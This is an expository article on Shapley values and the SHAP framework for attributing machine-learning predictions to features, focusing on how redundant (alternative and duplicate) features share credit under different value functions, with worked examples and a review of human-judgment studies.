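# Shapley values for explaining model predictions, and how they treat redundant features

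## Features as players: the Shapley value and two kinds of redundancy

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced total among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory in which players form groups and share what the group earns. Machine learning researchers now use the rule to explain the predictions of models that are too complicated to read directly. They treat the model's inputs as the players and its output as the total, and give each input a share. The best-known version is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework and software package that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

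The division of credit is hardest to judge when inputs overlap. Two inputs may contain the same information, or either one alone may be enough for the model to produce the same output. In both cases it is unclear how much credit each should get, and the answer depends on details of the method that users seldom see.

### From a prediction to a game

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel. Attributing a prediction to features means taking one input x, called the explained input, and working out how far each feature's value in x pushed the output f(x) up or down. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) starts with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Passengers overall had a 32% chance of survival, but a simple model gives this passenger a 67% chance. Being female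 accounts for the increase. Travelling third class lowered her predicted chance, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

In this game, a coalition is a set S of features that the method treats as present, with all others absent. The value function v(S) defines the model's output when only the features in S are present, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins S, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

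The value function needs the most care, because a trained model normally can't run with features missing. One common method holds the features in S at their values in x, lets the others vary as they do in the data, and averages the outputs. It then subtracts the model's average prediction so that the empty coalition is worth zero. Different methods can give redundant features very different Shapley values.

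Now let the features join one at a time, in some order, and credit each with its marginal contribution on arrival. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them. With n features there are n! orders, and feature i's share is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(features before i, with i) − v(features before i)].

Many orders put the same set S in front of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so grouping the orders by S gives an equivalent formula:

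φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

With three features, the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions gets 1/6, and the coalition of both other features gets 1/3. The subset form also takes less computation. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, but feature i could join only 512 coalitions.

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) gives a small example with the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4. The two features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so each averages 0 and the average prediction is 4. The input to be explained is x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3, and the model's output for it is 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. Knowing only x₁ moves the expected output from 4 to 5, so v({1}) = 1. Knowing only x₂ moves it from 4 to 3, so v({2})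 = −1. Knowing both leaves it at 4, so v({1,2}) = 0.

| Order of joining | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, then 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | −1 |

The prediction here equals the average because two equal and opposite contributions cancel, and the attribution shows both. The order of the features also made no difference, which is specific to additive models, where each feature has its own separate effect and the effects add up. When features interact or overlap, the rows of such a table differ, so the averaging matters.

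### Why this rule and no other

One could average the credits in many other ways. The usual argument for Shapley's way is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition. For features, this means that they account exactly for the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. The rule cannot play favourites between two features that are interchangeable in the game.
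- Null player (or dummy): a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. A feature that never moves the value gets a zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. If a model's output is the sum of the outputs of two smaller models, one can attribute each separately and add the results.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, and its efficiency axiom also covered players who never affect the value. Under that axiom, if only the members of some group T ever affect the value, they must share all of it between them.

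The Shapley value is unique only if all the axioms are required. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that for any two of symmetry, null player and additivity, some other rule satisfies those two but not the third. Anyone who wants to divide credit differently among redundant features must therefore give up at least one axiom, and can identify which.

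Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness, and Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, showed that it is unnecessary. Young kept symmetry and efficiency and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

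The proof in Young's 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, first derives the null player axiom from monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. If a player has identical marginal contributions in two games, monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's share must be the same in both. In the game where every coalition is worth zero, all players get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares sum to zero by efficiency, so everyone gets zero. A player who adds nothing in another game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, and so also gets zero. The rest of the proof breaks an arbitrary game into simple pieces and extends the result by induction.

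A feature's share depends only on its own marginal contributions, so other features affect the share only by changing how much that feature adds. Redundancy affects shares in this way, because when two features do the same job, whichever joins later adds less than it would have without the other.

### Correlated predictors and the route to SHAP

Statisticians arrived at the same average through a different problem, that of redundant predictors in linear regression. They often want to know how much each predictor contributes to R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that this question has a simple and unique answer when the predictors are uncorrelated. In observational data, predictors are typically correlated, so each one's contribution depends on which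 others are already in the model.

Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, give a simulated example with three predictors, the first two of which have a correlation of 0.7. Predictor 1 raises R² by 0.81 if it enters first, but by only 0.23 if it enters after predictor 2. Predictor 2 adds 0.69 when it enters first and 0.11 when it follows predictor 1. Averaging over all six orders gives 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, which sum to the full model's R² of 0.92. (The third share can be negative because Bell and colleagues measure R² on fresh data, where an extra predictor can do harm.)

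Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this averaging in a 1980 textbook, according to Grömping, and Kruskal made it known in 1987. He reasoned that crediting predictors in sequence works tolerably well when they have a natural order, and that averaging over all orders can rescue the idea when they don't. This reasoning didn't need game theory, but Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, came to the method from the Shapley value. They adopted it expressly to deal with multicollinearity, a strong correlation among predictors that can make a useful predictor's apparent contribution negative.

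With two predictors one can see exactly what the average does to correlated variables. Let both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, with true coefficients β₁ and β₂. Entering first, predictor 1 explains (β₁ + β₂ρ)² of the variance, which includes part of what belongs to predictor 2. Entering second, it explains β₁²(1 − ρ²). The average of the two is

β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ².

The last term moves credit from the stronger predictor to the weaker one, and it moves more as the correlation grows. This happens even if β₁ = 0, when the first predictor is not in the true equation at all. With β₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that predictor still gets about 0.4 of the 1.0 of variance that the two explain together.

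Some statisticians regard this as a defect, but Grömping thinks it depends on the causes behind the data. If the first predictor drives the second and the second drives the outcome, the first matters, whatever its coefficient. If the second predictor drives the first instead, a share of zero would be more sensible. The regression fits equally well in both cases, so Grömping sees the equalising term as a precaution against not knowing which is true.

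All this concerns a model's overall performance. Explaining a single prediction is a different task, as Bell and colleagues stress, though it uses the same formula. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to this task, again with redundancy in mind. Earlier general-purpose methods changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's counterexample is the logical expression (1 OR 1). If either value is masked alone, the result is still certain to be 1, so a one-at-a-time method treats both values as irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Considering every subset of features avoids this error because one subset has both values masked. The Shapley value then divides the credit equally between the two. The 2014 paper set out the approach for both classification and regression models, and in an experiment with 122 participants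 the explanations seemed to improve people's understanding of a model.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, also considered correlated inputs, but their goal was nearly the opposite of the regression statisticians'. Their example is a moving company that uses software to help with hiring. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the decisions, and which one the software relies on matters legally. To find out, they replace an input with a value drawn at random, independently of the other inputs, which breaks the correlation, and check whether the decisions change. If the software uses only lifting ability, gender gets an influence of zero. They average an input's influence over different sets of other inputs using the Shapley value, which earlier researchers had used to measure voting power.

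So a variable that the model does not use can receive a substantial share under the regression method and nothing under Datta and colleagues' method. Both methods use Shapley's formula and differ only in the value function. Lundberg and Lee inherited this choice along with the formula. They presented their first paper on the subject, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of Štrumbelj's method.

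### Alternative features and duplicate features

The (1 OR 1) example and the moving company involve different kinds of redundancy, and much confusion about SHAP comes from running them together.

Some alarms sound if they detect either smoke or heat. During a fire, such an alarm detects both, and either would have been enough to set it off. Smoke and heat are then alternative features, meaning that any one of them would be enough for the model to give its output. Whether features are alternatives depends on how the model works, which one can establish from the alarm's wiring without any data on fires. It also depends on the particular input. When there is smoke and no heat, the smoke alone sets off the alarm. When there is neither, the alarm stays silent because both are missing, and neither absence would be enough on its own.

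A medical data set might record each patient's height in both centimetres and inches. These are duplicate features, meaning features whose values determine one another in the data, exactly or nearly. Whether features are duplicates depends only on the data, not on any model trained on them.

A model can have either kind of redundancy without the other. Suppose smoke and heat readings are statistically independent in the alarm's building, with burnt toast causing most of the smoke and a sunny roof most of the heat. The two are still alternatives whenever they occur together. In the opposite case, a model computes a drug dose from height in centimetres and never reads the column in inches. The columns are perfect duplicates, but they are not alternatives, because the inches are an unused feature and changing them never changes the output. Or suppose a program flags a patient as tall only if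 the centimetre entry exceeds 190 and the inch entry exceeds 75. The entries always agree in practice, but they are not alternatives because the program needs both. If it instead accepted either entry, a tall patient's two heights would be both duplicates and alternatives.

Information theorists make a closely related distinction. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, study the information that two inputs both provide about an output. As *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach to the Specification of Neural Goal Functions* (2015) explains, they distinguish source redundancy, which arises because the inputs share information with each other, from mechanistic redundancy, which arises from how the mechanism produces its output. Mechanistic redundancy is less intuitive, but it can appear even when the inputs are fully independent.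 For example, an AND gate fed by two independent fair coin flips has 0.311 bits of shared information by several measures. The alarm is an OR gate, which is an AND gate with every value flipped, so it has the same amount of shared information under the same conditions.

*Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) varies the inputs of an AND gate gradually from identical to independent. When the inputs are identical, the redundancy is one bit and all of it comes from the source. The source part shrinks steadily to zero as the inputs become independent, and the remaining redundancy comes from the gate. The parallel with features is close but inexact, because these quantities are averages over all the values the inputs can take, whereas whether two features are alternatives depends on the single input being explained.

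## The SHAP framework of Lundberg and Lee

By 2016 several research groups had published methods for explaining a single prediction, and these methods could disagree. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee showed that six of them share one mathematical form. They then argued that, within this form, only the Shapley value has three properties that an explanation ought to have. Their argument covers how to divide credit among features once someone has chosen what the model outputs when some are absent. It leaves that choice open, and much of how Shapley values treat redundant features depends on it.

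### The explanation as a model of its own

A simple model needs no separate explanation, since anyone can read the coefficients of a short linear formula. For a complicated model f, Lundberg and Lee propose a second and simpler model g, the explanation model, which approximates f around one explained input x. Its input is a list z' of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Its output is a plain sum:

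g(z') = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz'ᵢ

Here φ₀ is the output with no features present, and φᵢ is the amount feature i adds when present. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations fit this formula an additive feature attribution method.

Comparing g with f requires a way to turn a list of ones and zeros back into an input that f can run on. An example in van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) uses a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into four quarters. The list (0, 1, 1, 0) stands for the same image with its first and last quarters painted black. The model's output for that image is the number that g should approximate at (0, 1, 1, 0). Painting those quarters grey instead would produce a different image and could change that number.

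The notation f_x(S) denotes the model's output when this mapping keeps the features in S and treats the rest as absent. The value function is then v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅).

For the earlier model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, the explanation at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3 is g(z') = 4 + z'₁ − z'₂, which is right for every coalition. No additive explanation is right for every coalition when the model is the alarm that sounds for either smoke or heat. Its output is 1 when it sounds and 0 otherwise, and an absent feature is given a reading of zero. During a fire, f_x is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for each of the other three. If smoke alone adds 1 and heat alone adds 1, an additive explanation gives 2 for the two together. An explanation that is right for the empty coalition and for both features together must therefore be wrong for at least one of the features alone. The additive form has only one number per feature,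 so it cannot show that either feature alone would have been enough.

### Six methods in one form

Three of the six methods already used Shapley's formula: Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and the Quantitative Input Influence of Datta and colleagues. Of the other three, LIME fits a small linear model around one prediction, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network.

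| Method | What stands in for an absent feature | How the method finds the credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | For text, the word's absence; for images, the average of neighbouring pixels | Weighted linear regression on altered copies of the input |
| DeepLIFT | A reference value that the user chooses | Backward rules whose credits sum to f(x) minus the reference output |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero | DeepLIFT's procedure with all reference activations at zero |
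| Shapley regression values | A new model, trained without the feature | Shapley's formula |
| Shapley sampling values | Values from the training data | Shapley's formula, estimated by sampling |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Random values, independent of the other inputs | A nearly identical sampling estimate |

So two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction because they divide the credit differently or because they define an "absent" feature differently, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem covers only how the credit is divided.

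### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask three things of an additive explanation:

- Local accuracy (the efficiency axiom): φ₀ and the credits of the features present in x add up to f(x).
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from x itself gets zero credit.
- Consistency (Young's strong monotonicity): if a change to the model lowers none of feature i's marginal contributions, φᵢ does not fall.

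Missingness applies only when the explained input x lacks a value, for instance because a measurement failed. It is not the null player axiom, and it does not guarantee an attribution of zero for a feature the model doesn't use.

By the theorem, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its credits are the Shapley values of the game that f_x defines. Lundberg and Lee base this on Young's 1985 result, adding missingness so that features absent from x get no credit. Young also required symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had also assumed in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency already implies it.

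The three properties don't guarantee that interchangeable features get equal credit. Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, and van Batenburg both show this with the same kind of rule, which fixes one order of joining and credits each feature with its marginal contribution in that order. The credits add up correctly because each step starts from the output where the last one ended. Consistency holds because each credit is a single marginal contribution. But in van Batenburg's example, the output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either and 3 with both, so the feature that joins first gets 1 and the other gets 2. Fisher proves that any weighted average over the orders also has the three properties. The mistake in the original proof is a step that swaps two features, which works only if their names can't affect the explanation.

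This gap matters most for redundant features. In the alarm example, the three properties as published allow all the credit to go to smoke and none to heat. Symmetry forces an equal split, so anyone who defends that split has to defend symmetry too.

Fisher doubts that symmetry is always desirable, and gives an invented example of Covid-19 screening. Before any checks, an analyst puts a health worker's chance of infection at 10%. A fever alone would raise it to 20%, but after a positive swab, a fever would only raise it from 96% to 99%. With a third fact, the absence of a cough, there are six possible orders, and the fever adds an average of about 7 percentage points across them. In practice, people check for fever before they take a swab, and the average across only the orders that follow this sequence is 10 points. Fisher thinks that weighting the orders unequally can be a sensible way to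 use such knowledge, and that equal weights remain a reasonable default without it.

Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by adding symmetry as a fourth property, and proves it by translating it into Young's. Both symmetry and consistency must apply only to features present in x. Otherwise a missing feature, whose credit must be zero, could force an equivalent present feature's credit to be zero too. Van Batenburg also corrects the formula, because the printed version gives credits that add up to 1 in a case where they should add up to 2. Fisher describes this as a small typo that Lundberg and Lee acknowledged in a list of errata. These corrections do not change what SHAP computes, because Lundberg and Lee always meant the ordinary Shapley value.

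### What the theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping". Fisher points out that the mapping can assign almost any outputs to the partial coalitions, as long as the full coalition gives f(x). Each such choice produces one set of Shapley values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Sundararajan and Najmi's main criticism in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) is that the axioms justify the Shapley value but not the value function Lundberg and Lee applied it to. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still describes the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

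The axioms are also statements about the game, which can differ from the model in ways that users care about. If the mapping uses correlations in the data to fill in absent features, a feature that the model f never uses can still change f_x(S) by carrying information about one that f does use. A null player is a feature that never changes f_x(S), so the unused feature is not a null player and gets credit without violating any axiom. Symmetry likewise applies to features that are interchangeable in the game, even if the model treats them very differently.

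### From a conditional expectation to one average input

Lundberg and Lee proved the theorem for any mapping, then chose a specific one to define SHAP values. SHAP values are the Shapley values of a conditional expectation f_x(S), which is the average output over inputs that share x's values for the features in S. Because this average is hard to compute, they replace it with easier quantities in two steps. In the formulas below, X is a random input from the data, and the subscript "rest" marks the features outside S.

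1. The definition is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It draws the absent features from the data given the values of the present ones, and so preserves the dependence between them. This is the conditional value function.
2. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the condition can go. That leaves E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. This is the interventional value function.
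3. If the model is also linear, the average output equals the output at the average input. The expression becomes f(x_S, E[X_rest]), which needs only one run of the model per coalition. The average input here serves as a baseline, a single reference input whose values replace those of absent features.

The chain of approximations connects older methods to the definition of SHAP values. Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence use the interventional expectation without also assuming that the model is linear. DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if its reference is the average input, the features are independent, and the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee equate LIME's mapping with the version that sets missing features to their averages.

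When the features are independent and the model is linear, all three expressions agree, and feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its coefficient times its deviation from its average. When the features are dependent, the three can give quite different answers. Suppose a model outputs the square of feature 1 and doesn't use feature 2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 2 with equal probability. The explained input is (2, 2), so the prediction is 4.

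| Value of a coalition | φ₀ | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional expectation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional expectation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Output at the average input | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under the conditional expectation, knowing either feature reveals the other. Whichever joins first raises the expected output from 2 to 4, and averaging over the orders gives each feature half of the gain. Without the condition, feature 2 changes nothing by joining, so feature 1 gets the whole gain. Replacing absent features with their averages still leaves feature 2 at zero but changes the total. The average of feature 1 is 1, so the starting output is the square of 1, which is 1, instead of the average of the squares, which is 2. This leaves 3 units to divide instead of 2.

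All three rows satisfy local accuracy, and each is the unique fair division of its own game. The first row is misleading for readers who want to know whether the model uses feature 2, and the zeros are misleading for those who want to know what they can learn about the prediction from feature 2.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simpler version of this example, in which the model returns feature 1 unchanged. They observe that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation but compute it with a marginal one. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, fills in absent features with values from the training data, regardless of whether those values are plausible alongside the present ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that the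 resulting explanations can be very wrong under strong dependence, even for a linear model, because the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) ignores correlations. Aas and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the conditional expectation better, while Janzing and colleagues think the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation, was the right definition from the start.

### The MNIST test

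Lundberg and Lee also tested the framework by comparing it with how people divide credit and by applying it to images. For the image test, they used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each explanation method scored the pixels of an 8 by how much they favoured "8" over "3". They then masked up to a fifth of the pixels, chosen by those scores to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the log odds between the two digits. Over 20 random images, methods closer to Shapley values did better. For example, a version of DeepLIFT revised to approximate Shapley values more closely outperformed the original.

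This was modest evidence even in 2017, because the test used one network and 20 images. It is also weak evidence about how methods treat redundancy. Masking is only one way to make a pixel absent, so the test depends on a choice that the theorem leaves open. Because the test removes many pixels together, it also can't show whether a method divided the credit sensibly among neighbouring pixels that carry the same information.

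In a published review, a reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called the claim that SHAP gives superior explanations "contentious". The reviewer gave the example of a network unit that responds only to a close match with some pattern. Given white noise, the unit outputs zero, and a person might say that no pixel mattered. Shapley values may still give positive credit to pixels that happen to fit the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The reviewer also asked for LIME to be added to the image comparison, as it was in the final paper, and later wrote that the authors had addressed these concerns.

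### SHAP in current use

By October 2025 the paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to van Batenburg. People also use SHAP to select features, not only to explain single predictions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe a growing practice of averaging the absolute SHAP values over many inputs and dropping the features with low scores. Redundancy could cause useful features to be dropped, because two duplicates that split their credit each look less important than either would alone.

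The software is still being actively developed. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0 in May 2026, after releases in November 2025 and March 2026. Some recent changes relate to overlapping features. In June 2025 the developers added CoalitionExplainer and an option for Winter values, a variant of the Shapley value for players in nested groups. Version 0.52.0 added a warning to the explainer for linear models when the data's covariance matrix is singular, as it is when one column records height in centimetres and another records it in inches.

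The term "SHAP value" still refers to more than one quantity. Sarpong and Commey report that Kernel SHAP uses the interventional value function by default. Tree SHAP, the fast method for models built from decision trees, offers both that function and one that estimates conditional expectations from the paths training data took through the trees. When features are correlated, the two functions can give different credits for the same prediction, so Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which one they used.

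The R package shapr, which grew out of Aas and colleagues' work at the Norwegian Computing Center, computes the conditional version for other kinds of model. The centre released a Python version, shaprpy, on the public package index in August 2025 (Norsk Regnesentral (2025)) and a new version of the R package in January 2026 (Norsk Regnesentral (2026)).

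## How averaging over orders splits credit when one feature is enough

The alarm that sounds for either smoke or heat is the simplest case of alternative features. We can write it as f = x₁ OR x₂, where x₁ = 1 means smoke and x₂ = 1 means heat. As before, the explained input is a fire that produces both, (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), so every coalition except the empty one has a value of 1.

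| Order of joining | Credit to smoke | Credit to heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke, then heat | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Heat, then smoke | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When smoke and heat are both present and either is enough to set off an alarm, whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. If there had been smoke but no heat, smoke would have received the full 1. The presence of heat halves smoke's credit, even though smoke could still have set off the alarm alone.

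The same reasoning works for any number of alternatives. With m of them, the first to join takes 1 and the rest take nothing. Each is first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m. Unused features make no difference, because they don't affect which of the alternatives comes first. (Duplicate features can also end up with equal shares, but that depends on the data and the value function.)

Splitting credit among redundant features can distort a ranking. Suppose a model's output is the OR of ten features plus 0.2 times an eleventh, and all eleven equal 1. By additivity, the eleventh feature gets a Shapley value of 0.2 and each of the other ten gets 0.1. The eleventh therefore ranks first, although any one of the other ten could raise the output five times as much on its own.

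### Features that are enough and features that are required

Two simpler methods can also score the pair. The first scores each feature by the value of the coalition that contains only that feature. The second, leave-one-out importance, scores each feature by the loss in value when only that feature is removed. For the fire, smoke and heat each score 1 alone, which adds up to 2 for an output of 1. Their leave-one-out scores are both 0, because the alarm still sounds when only one of them is removed.

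If the alarm instead sounds only when it detects both smoke and heat (f = x₁ AND x₂), the first feature to join changes nothing and the second gets all the credit. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each again gets 1/2.

| Measure, for each feature | OR alarm | AND alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored alone | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two simpler measures distinguish the alarms and the Shapley value doesn't. With two features, the Shapley value is exactly the average of the other two rows:

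φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Averaged over the two orders, smoke and heat each get a credit of (1 + 0)/2 for the OR alarm and (0 + 1)/2 for the AND alarm, which is 1/2 in both cases. But silencing the OR alarm requires removing both the smoke and the heat, while removing either one silences the AND alarm.

If an alarm has m interchangeable sensors and sounds when at least k of them are on, each sensor gets 1/m of the credit, whatever k is. The same is true of voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by the share of orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. By this measure, five equal voters each have a power of 1/5, whether a motion needs one vote, three or all five.

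Kumar and colleagues give a version with continuous features, in which the model multiplies d independent features that each have an average of zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is present, so each feature gets 1/d of the prediction regardless of its own value. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 1/2.

### When the reference is not all zeros

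An all-zero baseline compares the fire with a building in which nothing is happening. One can instead compare it with the building's ordinary mix of conditions. Suppose smoke and heat are independent and each equals 1 with probability p. (Because of the independence, the interventional and conditional value functions agree.)

The OR alarm has an average output of 1 − (1 − p)². Knowing that either feature is 1 raises the expected output to 1, so the first feature added contributes (1 − p)² and the second contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of (1 − p)²/2.

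The AND alarm outputs p² on average. Adding the first feature raises the expected output to p, a gain of p − p², and adding the second raises it to 1, a gain of 1 − p. The two gains average (1 − p²)/2.

| At p = 0.5 | OR alarm | AND alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average output | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gain from the first feature to join | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gain from the second | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.125 | 0.375 |

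The features' shares now differ between the two alarms only because the totals differ. The OR alarm sounds three quarters of the time on average, which leaves 0.25 to explain, and the two features split this equally, getting 0.125 each. The AND alarm sounds a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.75, so each feature gets 0.375.

A reader still can't identify the type of alarm from the explanation alone. If smoke and heat each occur about 13.4% of the time, the OR alarm has an average output of 0.25 and each feature gets a credit of 0.375. The AND alarm has the same numbers at p = 0.5. To tell the two apart, the reader also has to know how common smoke and heat are.

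Štrumbelj and Kononenko also got 1/8 for each value in their example, 1 OR 1. In their calculation, each value contributes 1/4 on its own, and a joint term of −1/4 corrects for the overlap. Half of the joint term goes to each value, which leaves 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. For AND, the separate contributions are also 1/4, but the joint term is +1/4, so each value gets 3/8. The sign of the joint term shows whether the alarm uses OR or AND, but that sign is lost when the method splits the term between the two shares. Interaction values keep the joint term separate.

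The relative gap between alternative and required features widens as features are added. At p = 0.5, five alternatives get (1 − p)⁵/5 each, or about 0.006, because an alarm that any of five features can trigger is nearly always on. Five features that are all required get (1 − p⁵)/5 each, or about 0.19. So a feature can have a tiny Shapley value even if it guarantees the output by itself.

Unequal frequencies also affect the two alarms differently. Suppose smoke is present 10% of the time and heat 90%. In the OR alarm, either one alone makes the output certain, so they still get equal shares of 0.045 each. In the AND alarm, smoke gets 0.855 and heat gets 0.055, because smoke is usually the missing condition.

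### The comparison with human judges

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee offered evidence that people divide credit in much the same way. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to assign credit in two simple stories, then compared the most common answer with SHAP and other methods. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the explanations of people who understand it.

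Thirty people judged a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Suppose the patient has both. The symptom added first raises the score by 5, and the second lowers it by 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The overlap is stronger than in the alarm example, because the second symptom lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged. Scoring each symptom alone would give 5 for each, and leave-one-out would give −3 for each.

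Another 52 people judged a story about three men who earn money together. Their profit in dollars equals the most quiz questions any one of them got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5.

| Order of joining | First man | Second man | Third man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
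| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Dividing the profit one dollar at a time gives the same answer more quickly. Either of the first two men could have earned the first four dollars, so they get $2 each. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar, so he gets all of it. If the third man had got 3 questions right, the profit would still be $5, but he would share the first three dollars equally with the others. The shares would become $2.50, $1.50 and $1, so he would take 50 cents from each of the other two.

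This maximum game also arises in many image-recognition networks, which contain units that pass on only the largest of their inputs. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm for such units whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, whereas the general formula takes exponential time.

In both stories, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. This is evidence against methods whose credits don't add up to the total or that treat equal contributors unequally, but it is much weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular. The most common answer isn't necessarily the majority's, and in the sickness story any rule that divides the score of 2 equally between the symptoms gives each symptom 1.

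The profit story is a better test because the men contribute unequally. Equal division would give each man $1.67. But dividing the profit in proportion to the men's scores would give $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which rounds to $3, $2 and nothing. So people who reach the Shapley answer may be dividing in proportion to the scores and rounding.

Two later studies, also on Mechanical Turk, added cases but had the same limitation. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people an AND model in which having both a fever and a cough raised a person's disease risk from 20 to 80. The largest group divided the 60 points equally, which matches the Shapley value of 30 each. Smaller groups favoured one symptom or the other. Because people also split credit equally when both features are required, their equal splits can't show that they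 regard the features as alternatives.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, had 33 people explain three patients' scores under each of four scoring rules, including versions of AND and OR. The Shapley-based methods matched the most common answer in all twelve cases. However, in all four rules, fever and cough are interchangeable and the third symptom, headache, has no effect. The cases therefore test whether people ignore an unused feature and give equal credit to symptoms that contribute equally, but not how they divide credit between two symptoms that contribute different amounts.

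### Experiments with unequal contributors

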